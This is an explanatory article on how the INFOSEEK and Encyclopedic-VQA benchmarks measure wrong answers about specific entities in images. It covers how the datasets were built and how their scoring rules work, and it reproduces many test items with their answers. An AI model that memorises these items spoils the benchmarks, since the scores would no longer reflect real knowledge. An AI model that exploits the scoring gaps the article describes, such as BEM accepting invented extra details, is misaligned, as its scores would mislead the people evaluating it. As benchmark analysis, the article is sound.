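# Wrong answers about specific entities in images: what the INFOSEEK and Encyclopedic-VQA benchmarks measure

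## What is an entity-specific visual question, and when is a wrong answer a hallucination?

The answer to an entity-specific visual question depends on exactly which thing a picture shows, such as which lighthouse or which species of moth. For example, someone might photograph a church and ask who designed it. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text as input and produce text, usually answer such questions with a name or a date, which is often wrong. Two benchmarks from 2023, INFOSEEK and Encyclopedic-VQA (VQA stands for visual question answering), measure how often models answer these questions correctly.

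*Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023) introduces its benchmark with two examples. One pairs a photograph of Point Reyes Lighthouse, on the coast of California, with a question about the year it was automated. The right answer is 1975. PaLI, a 17-billion-parameter Google VLM that then held the best score on the older OK-VQA benchmark, got it wrong.

A visual entity is the specific thing an image shows, at the level of one Wikipedia article, such as a named bridge or a single species of bird. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced INFOSEEK, uses the example of a church whose date of construction, 1955, is not visible in the image. To give that date, or to name Antonio Barluzzi as the designer, one has to know that the church is Dominus Flevit in Jerusalem. The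 paper contrasts the question about the date with one from OK-VQA, which asks on which days one would most commonly go to a building. Anyone who can see that the building is a church can answer "Sunday" without knowing which church it is.

### Two steps and four outcomes

Answering requires entity recognition, which means identifying the entity in the image, and then fact recall, which means producing the requested fact about it from memory. A text-only question usually removes the need for entity recognition because it names its subject. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a question about "the Eiffel Tower" and the same question about "this tower". In the lighthouse example, a model has to recognize the squat white tower with a red roof as Point Reyes, then recall that the answer is 1975.

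Both steps draw on parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its trained weights without looking anything up. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they contain no readable list of facts. A model may be unable to produce a fact that appeared in its training data. PaLI's training data included Wikipedia, the source of the benchmark's answers, and PaLI still missed the date. Mensink and colleagues suspect that such details appear too rarely on the web for a model to retain them. To measure parametric knowledge, researchers test a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed. The model is not trained on the benchmark's questions and gets no retrieved text to read. PaLI was tested on Encyclopedic-VQA this way.

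A model can arrive at a reply to the lighthouse question in four ways, because either step can fail and the model can also be right by accident. The answers below are illustrations, not outputs of PaLI.

| Outcome | What happens | Answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right entity, right fact | The model recognises Point Reyes and recalls the year of automation | 1975 | Correct |
| Right entity, wrong fact | The model recognises Point Reyes but gives the year of the tower's construction | 1870 | Wrong |
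| Wrong entity | The model takes the tower for Point Sur, another Californian lighthouse, and gives that lighthouse's year | 1972 | Wrong |
| Lucky guess | The model does not recognise the tower and picks a likely year | 1975 | Correct |

A model could plausibly reach the right answer by luck. Sixteen other Californian lighthouses were automated between 1970 and 1977, including two, Point Pinos and Piedras Blancas, in 1975, the same year as Point Reyes. A model that mistook Point Reyes for Point Pinos and correctly recalled the date for Point Pinos would get full marks.

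Some answers are easier to guess than dates. Mensink and colleagues asked PaLM, a language model that cannot take images, what a certain reptile eats. It answered "insects", which is what many reptiles eat. The number of eggs a particular reptile lays is much harder to guess. PaLM also got about a fifth of its answers right when a search system had given it the wrong passage of Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues, in the INFOSEEK paper, point out that a model can also work out where a building stands from other clues in the scene, without identifying the building. That is a reasonable inference, but a right answer reached this way is little evidence that the model recognised the entity.

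An experimenter therefore cannot tell from the mark alone which of the four outcomes occurred. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) developed a series of follow-up checks that distinguish the outcomes at least roughly. They drew some of their questions from the plant and animal part of Encyclopedic-VQA. To remove guessable questions, they replaced each photograph with a blank white canvas and discarded any question that at least one of their four models still answered correctly. They also dropped yes/no and either/or questions. Together, the two filters cut the species questions from 4,400 to 2,116.

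For the remaining questions, the experimenters tested recognition by asking the model whether the entity's true name fitted the picture, then asking the same about three false names of the same kind. The model had to accept the true name and reject all three false ones to be counted as recognizing the entity. In one example, the model was shown a photograph of Mukden Palace in Shenyang and asked which country the palace complex was in. It replied "In Beijing", which is the wrong city but in the right country. When asked whether the building was Mukden Palace, the model said no, it was the Forbidden City, so it had misidentified the entity. In another example, the model said a moth was native to the East Coast of North America. It accepted that the insect was a pale tussock moth, a species native to Europe and Asia, so its error was about the moth's range rather than its identity.

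Vo and colleagues then divide the wrong facts further by repeating the question with the entity's name included. If the model now answers correctly, the fact was in its weights but the model failed to recall it from the image, and they call it an "unrecallable fact". If the model fails again, they call it an "unknown fact". The reliability of these labels depends on the checks used to assign them. Confirming a name is easier than producing it unprompted, and the researchers acknowledge that a model can pass the recognition check even when its grasp of the entity is too coarse to answer the question.

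Retrieval changes the second step. A retrieval system searches a knowledge base, the fixed collection of Wikipedia articles that a benchmark supplies, and gives the model what it finds before the model answers. With the article on Point Reyes in its input, a model can read the year instead of recalling it, and the user can check the answer against a passage. The search still has to start from the photograph, so whichever part of the system matches the picture to an article must recognize the entity. The usual measure of that part is recall at k, the share of questions for which the correct article is among the first k results. Experimenters can also bypass the search and supply the correct entity, article or section themselves, a test condition known as an oracle.

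### Which wrong answers are hallucinations

For questions of this kind, a hallucination is a specific factual answer that is false or unsupported and that the model presents as knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of errors. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues note that such bluffs tend to be precise, "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

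An example from the INFOSEEK paper shows why the definition should require a precise answer. The question asks who designed a bridge, and the correct answer is Thomas Telford. BLIP2, one of the VLMs tested, answered "john nash", a real architect of Telford's time. InstructBLIP, a version of BLIP2 with further training, answered "architect". Both answers are wrong under the benchmark's rules, but only the first would give a user a false belief. "Architect" is useless, but nobody would mistake it for the designer's name.

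The word "unsupported" is harder to apply. A model that guesses 1975 without recognising Point Reyes has no basis for that date, so on a strict reading its answer is a hallucination even though it is true. Accuracy scores count it as correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a correct answer can also fail an exact-match test because the answer key lacks that wording, so a failed match does not by itself establish a hallucination. A false answer may also repeat a common human misconception rather than being a random guess.

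Research on images mostly used "hallucination" for a different error, mentioning objects that are not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied systems that describe pictures. One system captioned a photograph as a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. The paper called this object hallucination and measured it by dividing the number of absent objects in the captions by the number of all objects mentioned. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) narrowed the definition to cases where the caption asserts that the object is present. "A bench for people to sit on" doesn't count as hallucinating people because it doesn't claim that any are there, and "possibly a remote control" doesn't count because it is a hedge.

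In one count, 28.2% of the objects that the older model LLaVA-1.5 reported were absent from the picture, compared with 5.7% to 8.9% for four newer models. This large improvement does not mean the newer models are better at giving the date a lighthouse was automated, because object hallucination is checked against the picture and the date has to be checked against an encyclopedia. A model could describe every photograph without adding absent objects and still get every lighthouse's date wrong.

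Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, distinguish faithfulness hallucination, where the text conflicts with the image, from factuality hallucination, where it conflicts with established knowledge about the world. Their examples of faithfulness hallucination include describing apples as peaches and giving the wrong colour for a clock. Their example of factuality hallucination is a model that mistook the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. Their scheme thus treats misidentifying a landmark as a factual error, even though the mistake begins with the picture. This is convenient for entity-specific questions because it puts wrong entities and wrong facts in the same category, and both give the user a false statement about the world.

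A system that uses retrieval can also answer wrongly because it misreads the retrieved text or retrieves the wrong article. For example, the search might find the article on Point Reyes, but the model returns the construction date, 1870. Or the search might find the article on Point Sur, and the model correctly reads 1972 from it. Both answers are false but come from a retrieved text, so the remedy is better reading or better search rather than more knowledge in the weights. In a real case, Mensink and colleagues asked PaLI what a certain church had been fitted with in 1914 and gave it the Wikipedia section that contained the answer, electricity, but PaLI answered "steeple".

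Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, acknowledge that repeating a misleading text differs from making something up, but they count all incorrect answers as hallucinations so that their figures stay comparable across test conditions. This is defensible for a benchmark, but it means their hallucination rates with retrieved text include errors that the definition used here excludes.

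The remaining alternative to a right answer is abstention, in which the model declines to answer because it does not know or lacks evidence. Moratelli and colleagues call this deflection. They grant that it fails to meet the user's request, as a false answer does, but they consider it the better failure. It is hard to disagree, because a user who learns that the model cannot date the lighthouse will look elsewhere, but probably won't after being told 1972. A score that counts only right answers gives zero to both abstentions and false answers.

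### Why a wrong date is hard to catch

If a model calls the white tower at Point Reyes green, the user can see the mistake in the photograph. The user can't spot a wrong year this way, and 1972 is as plausible as 1975 for a Californian lighthouse. To catch the error, they would have to identify the lighthouse and look up its history, which is the work they hoped to avoid by asking. Most people can't rely on what they already know, either. Chen and colleagues estimate in the INFOSEEK paper that average adults can answer 70.8% of OK-VQA questions without a search engine, but only 4.4% of INFOSEEK questions.

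Mensink and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the model giving no explanation with its answer, but an explanation may not help much. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) studied how people check answers that an AI system has extracted from documents. Participants who saw explanations written by a language model judged answers quickly, but they trusted the system too much and were less likely to detect its errors. The study did not involve photographs, so its result applies here only by analogy. Still, it suggests that a source passage the user can read is more useful than a fluent justification from the same kind of system that produced the answer.

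Mensink and colleagues also write in their introduction that VLMs generally give such wrong answers "with high confidence", and they offer this as a reason for building the benchmark. Their experiments measure whether answers are correct and whether the search found the right text, but the paper reports no confidence figures.

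## How was INFOSEEK built, and how does it score an answer?

Chen and colleagues built INFOSEEK because models could do well on existing benchmarks without recognising any specific entity. They examined two of these benchmarks, OK-VQA and ViQuAE, and found a different weakness in each.

For *OK-VQA*, Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) showed crowd workers photographs of everyday scenes and asked for questions that needed outside knowledge and would fool a "smart robot". They kept 14,055 of the 86,700 questions after removing those that needed no outside knowledge and some of those with very common answers, such as "winter" for snowy scenes. One example shows a teddy bear and asks which American president is associated with it. As with the church and "Sunday", answering requires identifying only the kind of thing in the picture.

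Chen and colleagues had five adults sort 500 OK-VQA questions, 100 each. Of these questions, 70.8% needed no search engine. The adults could answer 50.8% by looking at the picture and another 20% from the question alone. A benchmark like this is a poor test of whether a model knows obscure facts, which is where language models are weakest.

ViQuAE asks for obscure facts, and 95.2% of its questions need a search, almost the same share as in INFOSEEK. Its weakness is that the wording often gives the entity away. Lerner, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *ViQuAE, a Dataset for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering about Named Entities*, started from written trivia questions and replaced the name in each with a picture and a vague phrase such as "this writer" or "he". The rest of the sentence can still identify the person. One converted question began "He is the only Prime Minister not born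 in the UK", which points to Bonar Law even without the picture. The researchers knew about this problem and checked 5,700 questions by hand, discarding 2,000 and rewording more than half of the rest, but they agreed only moderately on which ones to discard.

Many clues remained in the text of ViQuAE's questions. When Chen and colleagues gave PaLM the questions without the pictures, it answered 31.5% correctly, while the best system that could see the pictures managed 22.1%. This suggests that a model with enough trivia in its weights can often do without the pictures, but not that they are useless, because PaLM was a far larger model. In the same text-only test on INFOSEEK's human-written questions, PaLM scored 5.6%. Chen and colleagues also objected that 43% of ViQuAE's entities are people, which could reduce much of the task to recognising faces.

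### Photographs with known entities

INFOSEEK needs photographs whose exact subject is already known, so Chen and colleagues took them from OVEN, a test of entity recognition introduced in *Open-domain Visual Entity Recognition* (2023). OVEN combines 14 existing datasets and links their labels to Wikipedia articles. Software did much of the linking, but people had to correct it because a label such as "Tornado" can mean the weather or a type of aircraft. A model tested on OVEN gets a photograph and a question such as "What is the model of the car?" and must pick the right Wikipedia entry from about six million.

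INFOSEEK keeps the photographs and the links, but the answer to each question is a fact about the entity instead of its name. It uses the nine OVEN sources made for image recognition or retrieval and leaves out the five made for question answering. Two of the nine, ImageNet21k-P and SUN397, cover a wide range of objects and scenes. The others are more specialised: iNaturalist2017 (living things), Google Landmarks v2, Oxford Flower, Food101, Cars196, Aircraft and Sports100.

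INFOSEEK's entities vary in how specific they are because Wikipedia has articles on broad classes as well as on particular things. A sample of the training questions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, includes entities as specific as the Siamese cat and the Atlantic canary, and as broad as "Rodent" and "Amphibian". One question asks for the main food source of an amphibian, and the listed answer is "worm". A model can answer that without identifying the species in the image.

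### The questions people wrote

The smaller part of INFOSEEK consists of 8,931 test questions about 806 entities. Chen and colleagues trained 30 annotators and split the work into two stages so that the people who wrote the questions didn't see the answers.

In the first stage, an annotator saw photographs of an entity, a description of about 15 words and the section titles of its Wikipedia article. The annotator then wrote three to five questions they were curious about. The rules excluded yes/no questions, questions about visible features such as colour, and questions that named the entity or reworded the description.

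In the second stage, different annotators received the questions and the full article. They looked for the shortest stretch of text that answered each question, copied a sentence as evidence, and marked the answer as a date, a quantity or other text (which the paper calls a "string"). Three experts then reviewed the results and reworded questions where a photograph showed more than one candidate, for example by specifying which building was meant. The experts later judged 95% of a sample of answers correct.

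This order matters because a question writer who hasn't seen the answer doesn't know what the text can supply, and so is closer to the position of a user with a photograph and no article. However, Chen and colleagues dropped every question that the article could not answer, because they considered the dataset hard enough already. As a result, INFOSEEK contains no questions for which the only right response is that the source does not contain the answer.

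### The questions made from Wikidata

Human annotation was too expensive for the much larger set of questions needed for training, so Chen and colleagues generated about 1.35 million more examples, covering 11,481 entities, from Wikidata. This public database stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. In one triple, for example, the subject is the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, the relation is country of origin and the object is Switzerland.

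Annotators wrote one or two question templates for each of 300 chosen relations. A template has a blank for the general kind of thing in the picture and, where needed, another for a unit of measurement. With "animal" in the blank, one template becomes "Which country does this animal come from?", with the answer "Switzerland". A program then pairs the question with photographs of the breed.

The automatically generated questions are repetitive and sometimes odd. *Cross-modal Retrieval for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (Lerner, Ferret and Guinaudeau, 2024) reports only 1,498 distinct wordings in the whole automatic part, so each is used in about 900 examples on average. The blank can also be filled with the wrong word, as in a training question about an orangutan that reads "for the island in the image, what do they commonly eat?"

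Volunteers edit Wikidata and Wikipedia separately, so a fact in one may be missing from the other or contradict it. Chen and colleagues therefore kept a question only if they could find its answer in the entity's Wikipedia article. They required an exact or nearly exact match for text and allowed dates to differ by a year. For quantities, they extracted the numbers from the article and applied the same tolerance as in scoring. Even so, Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, later found that the articles did not support about 22% of INFOSEEK's answers. A check on numbers can also miss a wrong unit, which may be why the answer to one training question gives the African elephant's gestation as 21 to 23 days, when it is about 22 months.

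The last step was to thin out the commonest kinds of question. Chen and colleagues took each combination of a relation and a category of entity, such as the country of origin of an animal, and compared its share of all the triples (P) with the average share for a combination (P′). They then removed examples at random with this probability:

1 − √(min(1, P′ / P))

A combination four times as common as the average loses half of its examples, and one nine times as common loses two-thirds. Combinations at or below the average lose none. The researchers applied the same method to the answers within each relation, so that a model could not do well by always giving the most popular one. To test how well such guessing would work, they grouped questions by shared four-word phrases and always gave the most common training answer for the group. This scored 3.2% on the automatic test questions.

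The two parts differ in more than size:

| | Human part | Automatic part |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 8,931 | about 1.35 million |
| Entities | 806 | 11,481 |
| Distinct question wordings | 2,022 | 1,498 |
| Source of the answers | Wikipedia articles | Wikidata, checked against Wikipedia |
| Dates, quantities, other text (test questions) | 26.8%, 26.4%, 46.8% | 4.8%, 22.9%, 72.3% |
| Use | Testing | Training, validation and testing |

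Date questions make up over a quarter of the human-written set but less than a twentieth of the automatically generated test set. Being bad at dates therefore lowers a model's score far more on the human-written set, so the two scores are not interchangeable.

### Why memorising the training set doesn't help

The automatic part has 934,048 examples for training, 73,620 for validation during model development, and 347,980 for testing. Chen and colleagues divided the evaluation questions into an unseen-entity split, whose entities never appear in training, and an unseen-question split, whose entities appear in training but with different questions.

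Suppose the training set gives the weight of a Pembroke Welsh Corgi. An unseen question might ask how long the breed lives, and an unseen entity might be a breed that the training set never mentions. A model that had memorized every training answer would not know the answer in either case. It must have learned it earlier, when it was trained on general web data, or look it up.

The splits prevent a model from copying a fact it memorised in training, but training on INFOSEEK can still help it guess. The model learns what form of answer the benchmark expects, and it may learn useful visual patterns. Chen and colleagues give the example of Amberd, a site in Armenia that was absent from the training set. BLIP2 named the right country for 2 of 11 photographs of Amberd before training and for 10 of 11 afterwards. The training set included other places in Armenia, so BLIP2 may have learned what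 Armenian buildings look like rather than recalled anything about Amberd. Answers also recur across the splits. Lerner, Ferret and Guinaudeau put the overlap between training and validation answers at 48%.

### With and without a knowledge base

Chen and colleagues define two protocols, which specify what information a system may use. Under the No-KB protocol ("KB" is short for knowledge base), a model may first train on INFOSEEK's photographs, questions and answers. In the test, it gets only the photograph and the question, and must answer from the knowledge stored in its parameters. Reports of a No-KB score therefore need to state whether the model was trained on INFOSEEK.

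Under the With-KB protocol, the training data also include the name of the entity in each photograph, and the system can search a knowledge base of 100,000 Wikipedia articles with their main images. In the test, the system again gets only the photograph and the question, so it has to identify the entity itself. The knowledge base contains INFOSEEK's own entities plus frequent entities from the rest of Wikipedia. The search is easier than it would be in practice, because the whole of English Wikipedia has about 60 times as many candidates.

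Chen and colleagues tested two With-KB pipelines, only one of which reads the articles. In the first, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, found the most similar entry, and PaLM received that entry's name and answered from memory, so the knowledge base helped only with entity recognition. In the second, CLIP picked five entries, and a reading model called Fusion-in-Decoder composed an answer from the first 20 passages of each, 100 in total.

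### How an answer gets its mark

INFOSEEK marks each reply as right or wrong, with a different rule for each type of answer.

A text reply must exactly match an accepted answer. In the automatic part, the accepted answers include alternative names from Wikidata and average 4.5 per question. For the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, they include "Switzerland", "Swiss Confederation", "Schweiz" and "CH". A reply of "the Swiss Alps" fails, and so does a full sentence containing "Switzerland". To avoid losing marks this way, Chen and colleagues ended their prompt to BLIP2 with "Short answer:". Where Wikidata records several facts, any one is enough, so "flood" and "wetland" are both correct for a question about the effect of beavers.

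INFOSEEK accepts dates in different formats and allows an error of one year, because historians often have only an estimate. The church of Dominus Flevit dates from 1955, so 1954 and 1956 also get full marks even though they are wrong, while 1957 does not.

For quantities, a single reference value becomes a range that extends 10% either way, so a reference of 10 cm becomes 9 to 11 cm. If Wikidata already gives a range, such as 2 to 3 kg for the maximum weight of a Chihuahua, the rule uses that range as it stands. A reply with one number is correct if it falls inside the range. A reply with a range is correct if the overlap is at least 50%, where the overlap is the length that the two ranges share divided by the total length that they cover between them. With a reference of 10 cm, the rule works like this:

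| Reply | Comparison with 9–11 cm | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8 cm | Inside the range | Correct |
| 12 cm | Outside the range | Wrong |
| 9–12 cm | Shares 2 cm out of 3, or 67% | Correct |
| 10–12 cm | Shares 1 cm out of 3, or 33% | Wrong |
| 5–6 cm | Shares nothing | Wrong |

The reply "10–12 cm" fails even though it contains the true value. The rule discourages hedging with very wide ranges, but it also penalises some reasonable ones.

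Because the tolerance is a percentage, the accepted range is wider for large numbers than for small ones. The reference answer for the gestation of cattle is 285 days, and any reply from 257 to 313 days passes. The reference answer for the number of offspring a Pomeranian dog can have at once is 2.4, so the accepted range is 2.16 to 2.64. That range contains no whole number, so "2" and "3" are both wrong. "2 to 3" also fails, with an overlap of 48%.

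The last step combines the two splits. Chen and colleagues work out the accuracy on unseen questions and on unseen entities separately, then take the harmonic mean, as OVEN does with its own seen and unseen entities. PaLI-X, a larger successor to PaLI, scored 23.5% on unseen questions and 20.8% on unseen entities in the automatic part:

2 / (1/23.5 + 1/20.8) = 22.1

The ordinary average is almost the same here, but the two averages differ more when the scores on the two splits are further apart. A model that scored 40% on unseen questions and 5% on unseen entities would have an ordinary average of 22.5% but a harmonic mean of only 8.9%. The harmonic mean therefore keeps a model from offsetting poor results on new entities with good results on familiar ones. The formula also gives both splits equal weight, although unseen entities account for 72% of the automatic test questions.

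### What later papers report as an INFOSEEK score

The answers to the automatic test questions are not public, so most outside researchers use the validation set instead, as *UniHEAR* (2026) does. Studies differ in how many of its questions they use. *QKVQA* (2026) uses 71,335 of the 73,620 validation questions because its knowledge base is reduced, while *Progressive Multimodal Search and Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports results on a subset of 5,000.

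*MMSearch-R1* (2025), a paper about a system trained to search the web, sampled 2,000 INFOSEEK questions and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each reply agreed with the reference answer. GPT-4o can accept "It comes from Switzerland", which exact matching rejects. The same replies can therefore get different scores from GPT-4o and from the original rules.

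## How was Encyclopedic-VQA built, and how does it score an answer?

Encyclopedic-VQA came out in the same year as INFOSEEK and asks the same sort of question. The main difference is that Mensink and colleagues recorded which section of which Wikipedia article supports each answer. An experimenter can therefore check whether a system that answered correctly also found the right section.

The photographs in Encyclopedic-VQA come from two collections. iNaturalist 2021 has 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species, sorted into 11 broad groups such as birds, insects and plants. Google Landmarks v2 has 4 million photographs of 200,000 landmarks, including castles, bridges and lakes. INFOSEEK uses the same landmark collection, an earlier release of iNaturalist and seven other sources.

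The knowledge base is a copy of two million English Wikipedia articles, with their pictures, as they stood on 13 August 2022. The fixed date determines which answer counts as correct for facts that change, such as the size of an animal population.

A label in an image collection does not always correspond to a single article. Mensink and colleagues found a one-to-one match for 80% of the species and 50% of the landmarks, and made questions only about those. This avoids most confusion over which article a label refers to, but the excluded landmarks presumably include many too obscure to have their own article.

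The finished dataset has 221,000 question-answer pairs about 16,700 entities. Each pair comes with up to five photographs of its entity, which gives slightly over a million examples.

### Four types of question

For the templated questions, the researchers started with ten questions for each group of entities, such as "Who founded this monastery?" Annotators then looked for the answer in the article on a particular monastery. For Horezu Monastery in Romania, they gave the answer as Prince Constantin Brâncoveanu and marked the supporting text. They never saw a photograph, so they did not need to recognize the monastery. If the article had no answer, the researchers dropped the question, as INFOSEEK's researchers did. On average, 4.3 of the ten questions remained for a species and 3.4 for a landmark.

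Templates give little variety, so most of the dataset consists of automatically generated questions. A question-writing model turned statements from each section of an article into questions, typically hundreds per article. Mensink and colleagues kept only the questions that named the entity, which cut the number twentyfold, and removed near-duplicates. Annotators then checked each remaining question and answer against the source section and approved about 80%. For example, one question generated from the article on the shrub *Acacia paradoxa* is about what the new leaves of this plant are covered in, and the answer is "hairs".

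These questions differ from the ones people wrote for INFOSEEK because the answer was chosen before the question. Few people looking at a photograph of a church would ask what it was fitted with in 1914 unless they had already read that it was fitted with electricity. Chen and colleagues draw a similar contrast in the INFOSEEK paper, describing Encyclopedic-VQA as focused on scale and reliant on model-generated annotations.

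Multi-answer questions require a list. In one example, the image shows the Icelandic lake Úlfljótsvatn, the question is what fish live there, and the listed answers are trout and lake char. Mensink and colleagues selected generated questions that were likely to have several answers, and annotators checked and completed each list.

Two-hop questions require facts from two articles. One example starts with a photograph of a lion and a simple question about its main competitor for food, which is the spotted hyena. The spotted hyena has its own article, so it can serve as a "bridge entity", an answer about which one can ask a further question. The second question asks for the hyena's population size, which is between 27,000 and 47,000. PaLM then merged the two:

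*What is the population size of the main competitor for food of this animal?*

To answer from the knowledge base, a system has to recognise the lion, find the hyena in the lion's article and then find the number in the hyena's article, so the dataset lists two supporting sections for each two-hop question.

PaLM often merged questions badly, so Mensink and colleagues added a check. They gave PaLM the two original questions with their answers and asked it the merged question. If its reply differed from the answer to the second question, they discarded that merged question. They also manually removed unsuitable bridges such as "yes", "blue" and "heavy". They inspected 100 of the merged questions and found that 88 were correct.

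Some two-hop questions can be answered without recognising the exact entity in the image. In one example, the image shows Rådhuspladsen, a square in Copenhagen, and the question asks which amusement park is in the same city. A model that recognises Copenhagen but not the square can still answer "Tivoli Gardens".

The test set has a different mix of types from the dataset as a whole:

| Type | Question-answer pairs | Of these, in the test set |
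|---|---|---|
| Templated | 15,328 | 1,000 |
| Automatically generated | 157,941 | 2,750 |
| Multi-answer | 25,329 | 1,000 |
| Two-hop | 22,440 | 1,000 |
| Total | 221,038 | 5,750 |

### Why the questions say "this church"

The question generator produced questions that named their subject, such as "Where is the Église Saint-Cannat located?" A language model could answer that without a photograph, so Mensink and colleagues had PaLM replace each name with a type of thing, in three written steps. For this example, PaLM first stated that the Église Saint-Cannat is a church, then changed "church" to "this church", and finally rewrote the question as "Where is this church located?"

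The answer to the rewritten question depends on which church is meant, so a model has to identify the church from the photograph. The same is true of templated questions such as "Who founded this monastery?", which appears many times in the dataset with different answers. A model that has memorised the question-answer pairs still can't choose the right founder without identifying the monastery.

PaLM's most common mistake was to copy the question unchanged, leaving the name in. Mensink and colleagues filtered out those copies and judged 90 of a sample of 100 rewritten questions correct. The published files also keep the original wording, which includes the name, so researchers can give it to a text-only model to test fact recall separately.

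Some questions can be answered without the photograph even after the name is removed. About 175,000 of the 221,000 pairs have a uniquely worded question, and detailed wording can narrow down the answer. Some answers are also easy to guess, such as "hairs" for what covers a plant's new leaves.

### What the test set contains

The test set is small because it pairs each question with only one photograph. Of its 5,750 questions, 3,000 are about species and 2,750 about landmarks. None of the photographs appear in the training or validation sets. About two-thirds of the questions and half of the answers in the validation and test sets are absent from training, but only about 17% of the entities are. A label in the published files identifies the questions about new entities, so researchers can score them separately.

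Papers differ in which test questions they use. The main results in the original paper cover only the 3,750 templated and automatically generated questions. *UniHEAR* reports on about 4,700 "single-hop" questions, which need only one article. That number fits only if the 1,000 multi-answer questions are included, so its score and the original ones cover different sets of questions. Some of the test set's image links have also expired, according to *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026).

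The small size also limits how precisely a score can separate two systems. If the questions were independent, a score of 50% on 3,750 questions would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,750) ≈ 0.016

On the 1,000 two-hop questions alone, the margin of error would be about 3.1 points. A one-point lead on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

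### How BEM marks an answer

Encyclopedic-VQA usually has one reference answer per question, and a correct reply may word it differently. For example, one question asks where a hotel got its name, and the reference answer is "the Menger family". Exact matching would reject "William and Mary Menger", but the benchmark's scoring program, which Mensink and colleagues published with the data, accepts it and rejects "the Baker family".

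The program uses BEM (BERT Matching), a classifier built on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Bulian, Buck and colleagues trained it on human judgements of answers to SQuAD, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia passages (*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, 2022). Raters saw a question, the passage, the reference answer and a system's answer. They judged whether the system's answer could replace the reference without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading. BEM learned to predict these judgements from about 9,000 examples.

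BEM takes the question, the reference answer and the reply, and gives the reply a score between 0 and 1. Encyclopedic-VQA counts the reply as correct if the score is at least 0.5. If a question has several reference answers, it uses the highest score.

On new SQuAD answers, BEM agreed with the human raters about 90% of the time, close to the 92% rate at which two raters agreed with each other. A common measure based on shared words agreed with the raters 76% of the time. On 300 answers to a harder set of questions, BEM matched the researchers' own judgement 87% of the time.

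BEM isn't given the photograph or the Wikipedia article, so it can compare a reply with the reference but cannot check any additional claims. Bulian and colleagues warn that a generative model may add invented details, such as a middle name or a more precise date, and they found in a small experiment that BEM generally accepts them. If a model answered that Point Reyes Lighthouse was automated "in March 1975", BEM might well give it full marks even if the month were invented. This is a serious weakness when the score is used to measure hallucination.

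### How lists are marked

For multi-answer questions, the program first compares the reply with the reference list as two sets. It divides the number of items they share by the number of different items in the two lists together. A result of at least 0.5 counts as correct. If the result is lower, BEM compares the two lists as pieces of text and decides. For the lake with trout and lake char, the rule works like this:

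| Reply | Shared items ÷ all items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| trout, lake char | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | Correct |
| trout | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | Correct |
| trout, lake char, pike, carp | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | Correct |
| trout, pike | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 | BEM decides |
| brown trout, lake char | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 | BEM decides |

The last row shows why the second stage is useful, because "brown trout" is a sensible answer that does not match "trout" exactly. The third row shows a drawback of the first stage, which can give a reply full marks even when half of its items are not on the reference list.

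### How well BEM agrees with a human judge

Mensink and colleagues tested BEM on their own benchmark. They drew 100 questions from the test set and had six experts answer 50 each using the Wikipedia article, which gave three answers per question. Another person then judged whether each answer matched the reference. BEM's rating matched that person's in 96% of cases. It was stricter in 3% and more lenient in 1%.

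Exact matching agreed with the human in only 68% of cases, even though the researchers relaxed it to allow, for example, an error of one year. In every disagreement, exact matching had rejected a correct answer. With one reference answer per question, it would have marked about a third of the experts' answers wrong only because of their wording, which is a strong argument for using BEM.

The 96% is weaker evidence that BEM rejects wrong answers. The experts had the article, and for 86% of the questions most of them gave the reference answer, so the sample contained relatively few wrong answers. VLMs answering from memory produce many more, often plausible ones, which are the hardest to reject. BEM was too lenient on 1% of all the answers, so it must have accepted more than 1% of the wrong ones.

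*Revisiting NLI* (2025) describes BEM as one of several early methods that agree only modestly with people when a correct answer is worded very differently from the reference. Large language models now score answers better than BEM does, but they cost more to run and have biases of their own, such as a preference for longer answers. Papers on Encyclopedic-VQA, including *UniHEAR* (2026), still use BEM, which keeps their scores comparable with the original results.

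### Encyclopedic-VQA and INFOSEEK side by side

| | INFOSEEK | Encyclopedic-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | About 11,000, including landmarks, animals, food, cars and aircraft | 16,700 species and landmarks |
| Origin of answers | Wikidata for the automatic part, Wikipedia for the human part | Wikipedia |
| Knowledge base | 100,000 articles | 2 million articles |
| Marked evidence | A copied sentence for human-written questions only | Article and section for every question |
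| Marking | Exact match with alternative names; tolerance for dates and quantities | BEM; set overlap for lists |
| Overall score | Harmonic mean of unseen questions and unseen entities | Share of answers marked correct |
| Training, validation and test examples | 934,048; 73,620; 347,980, plus 8,931 human-written test questions | 1,016,251; 13,591; 5,750 |
| New entities | 72% of automatic test questions | About 17% of test entities |

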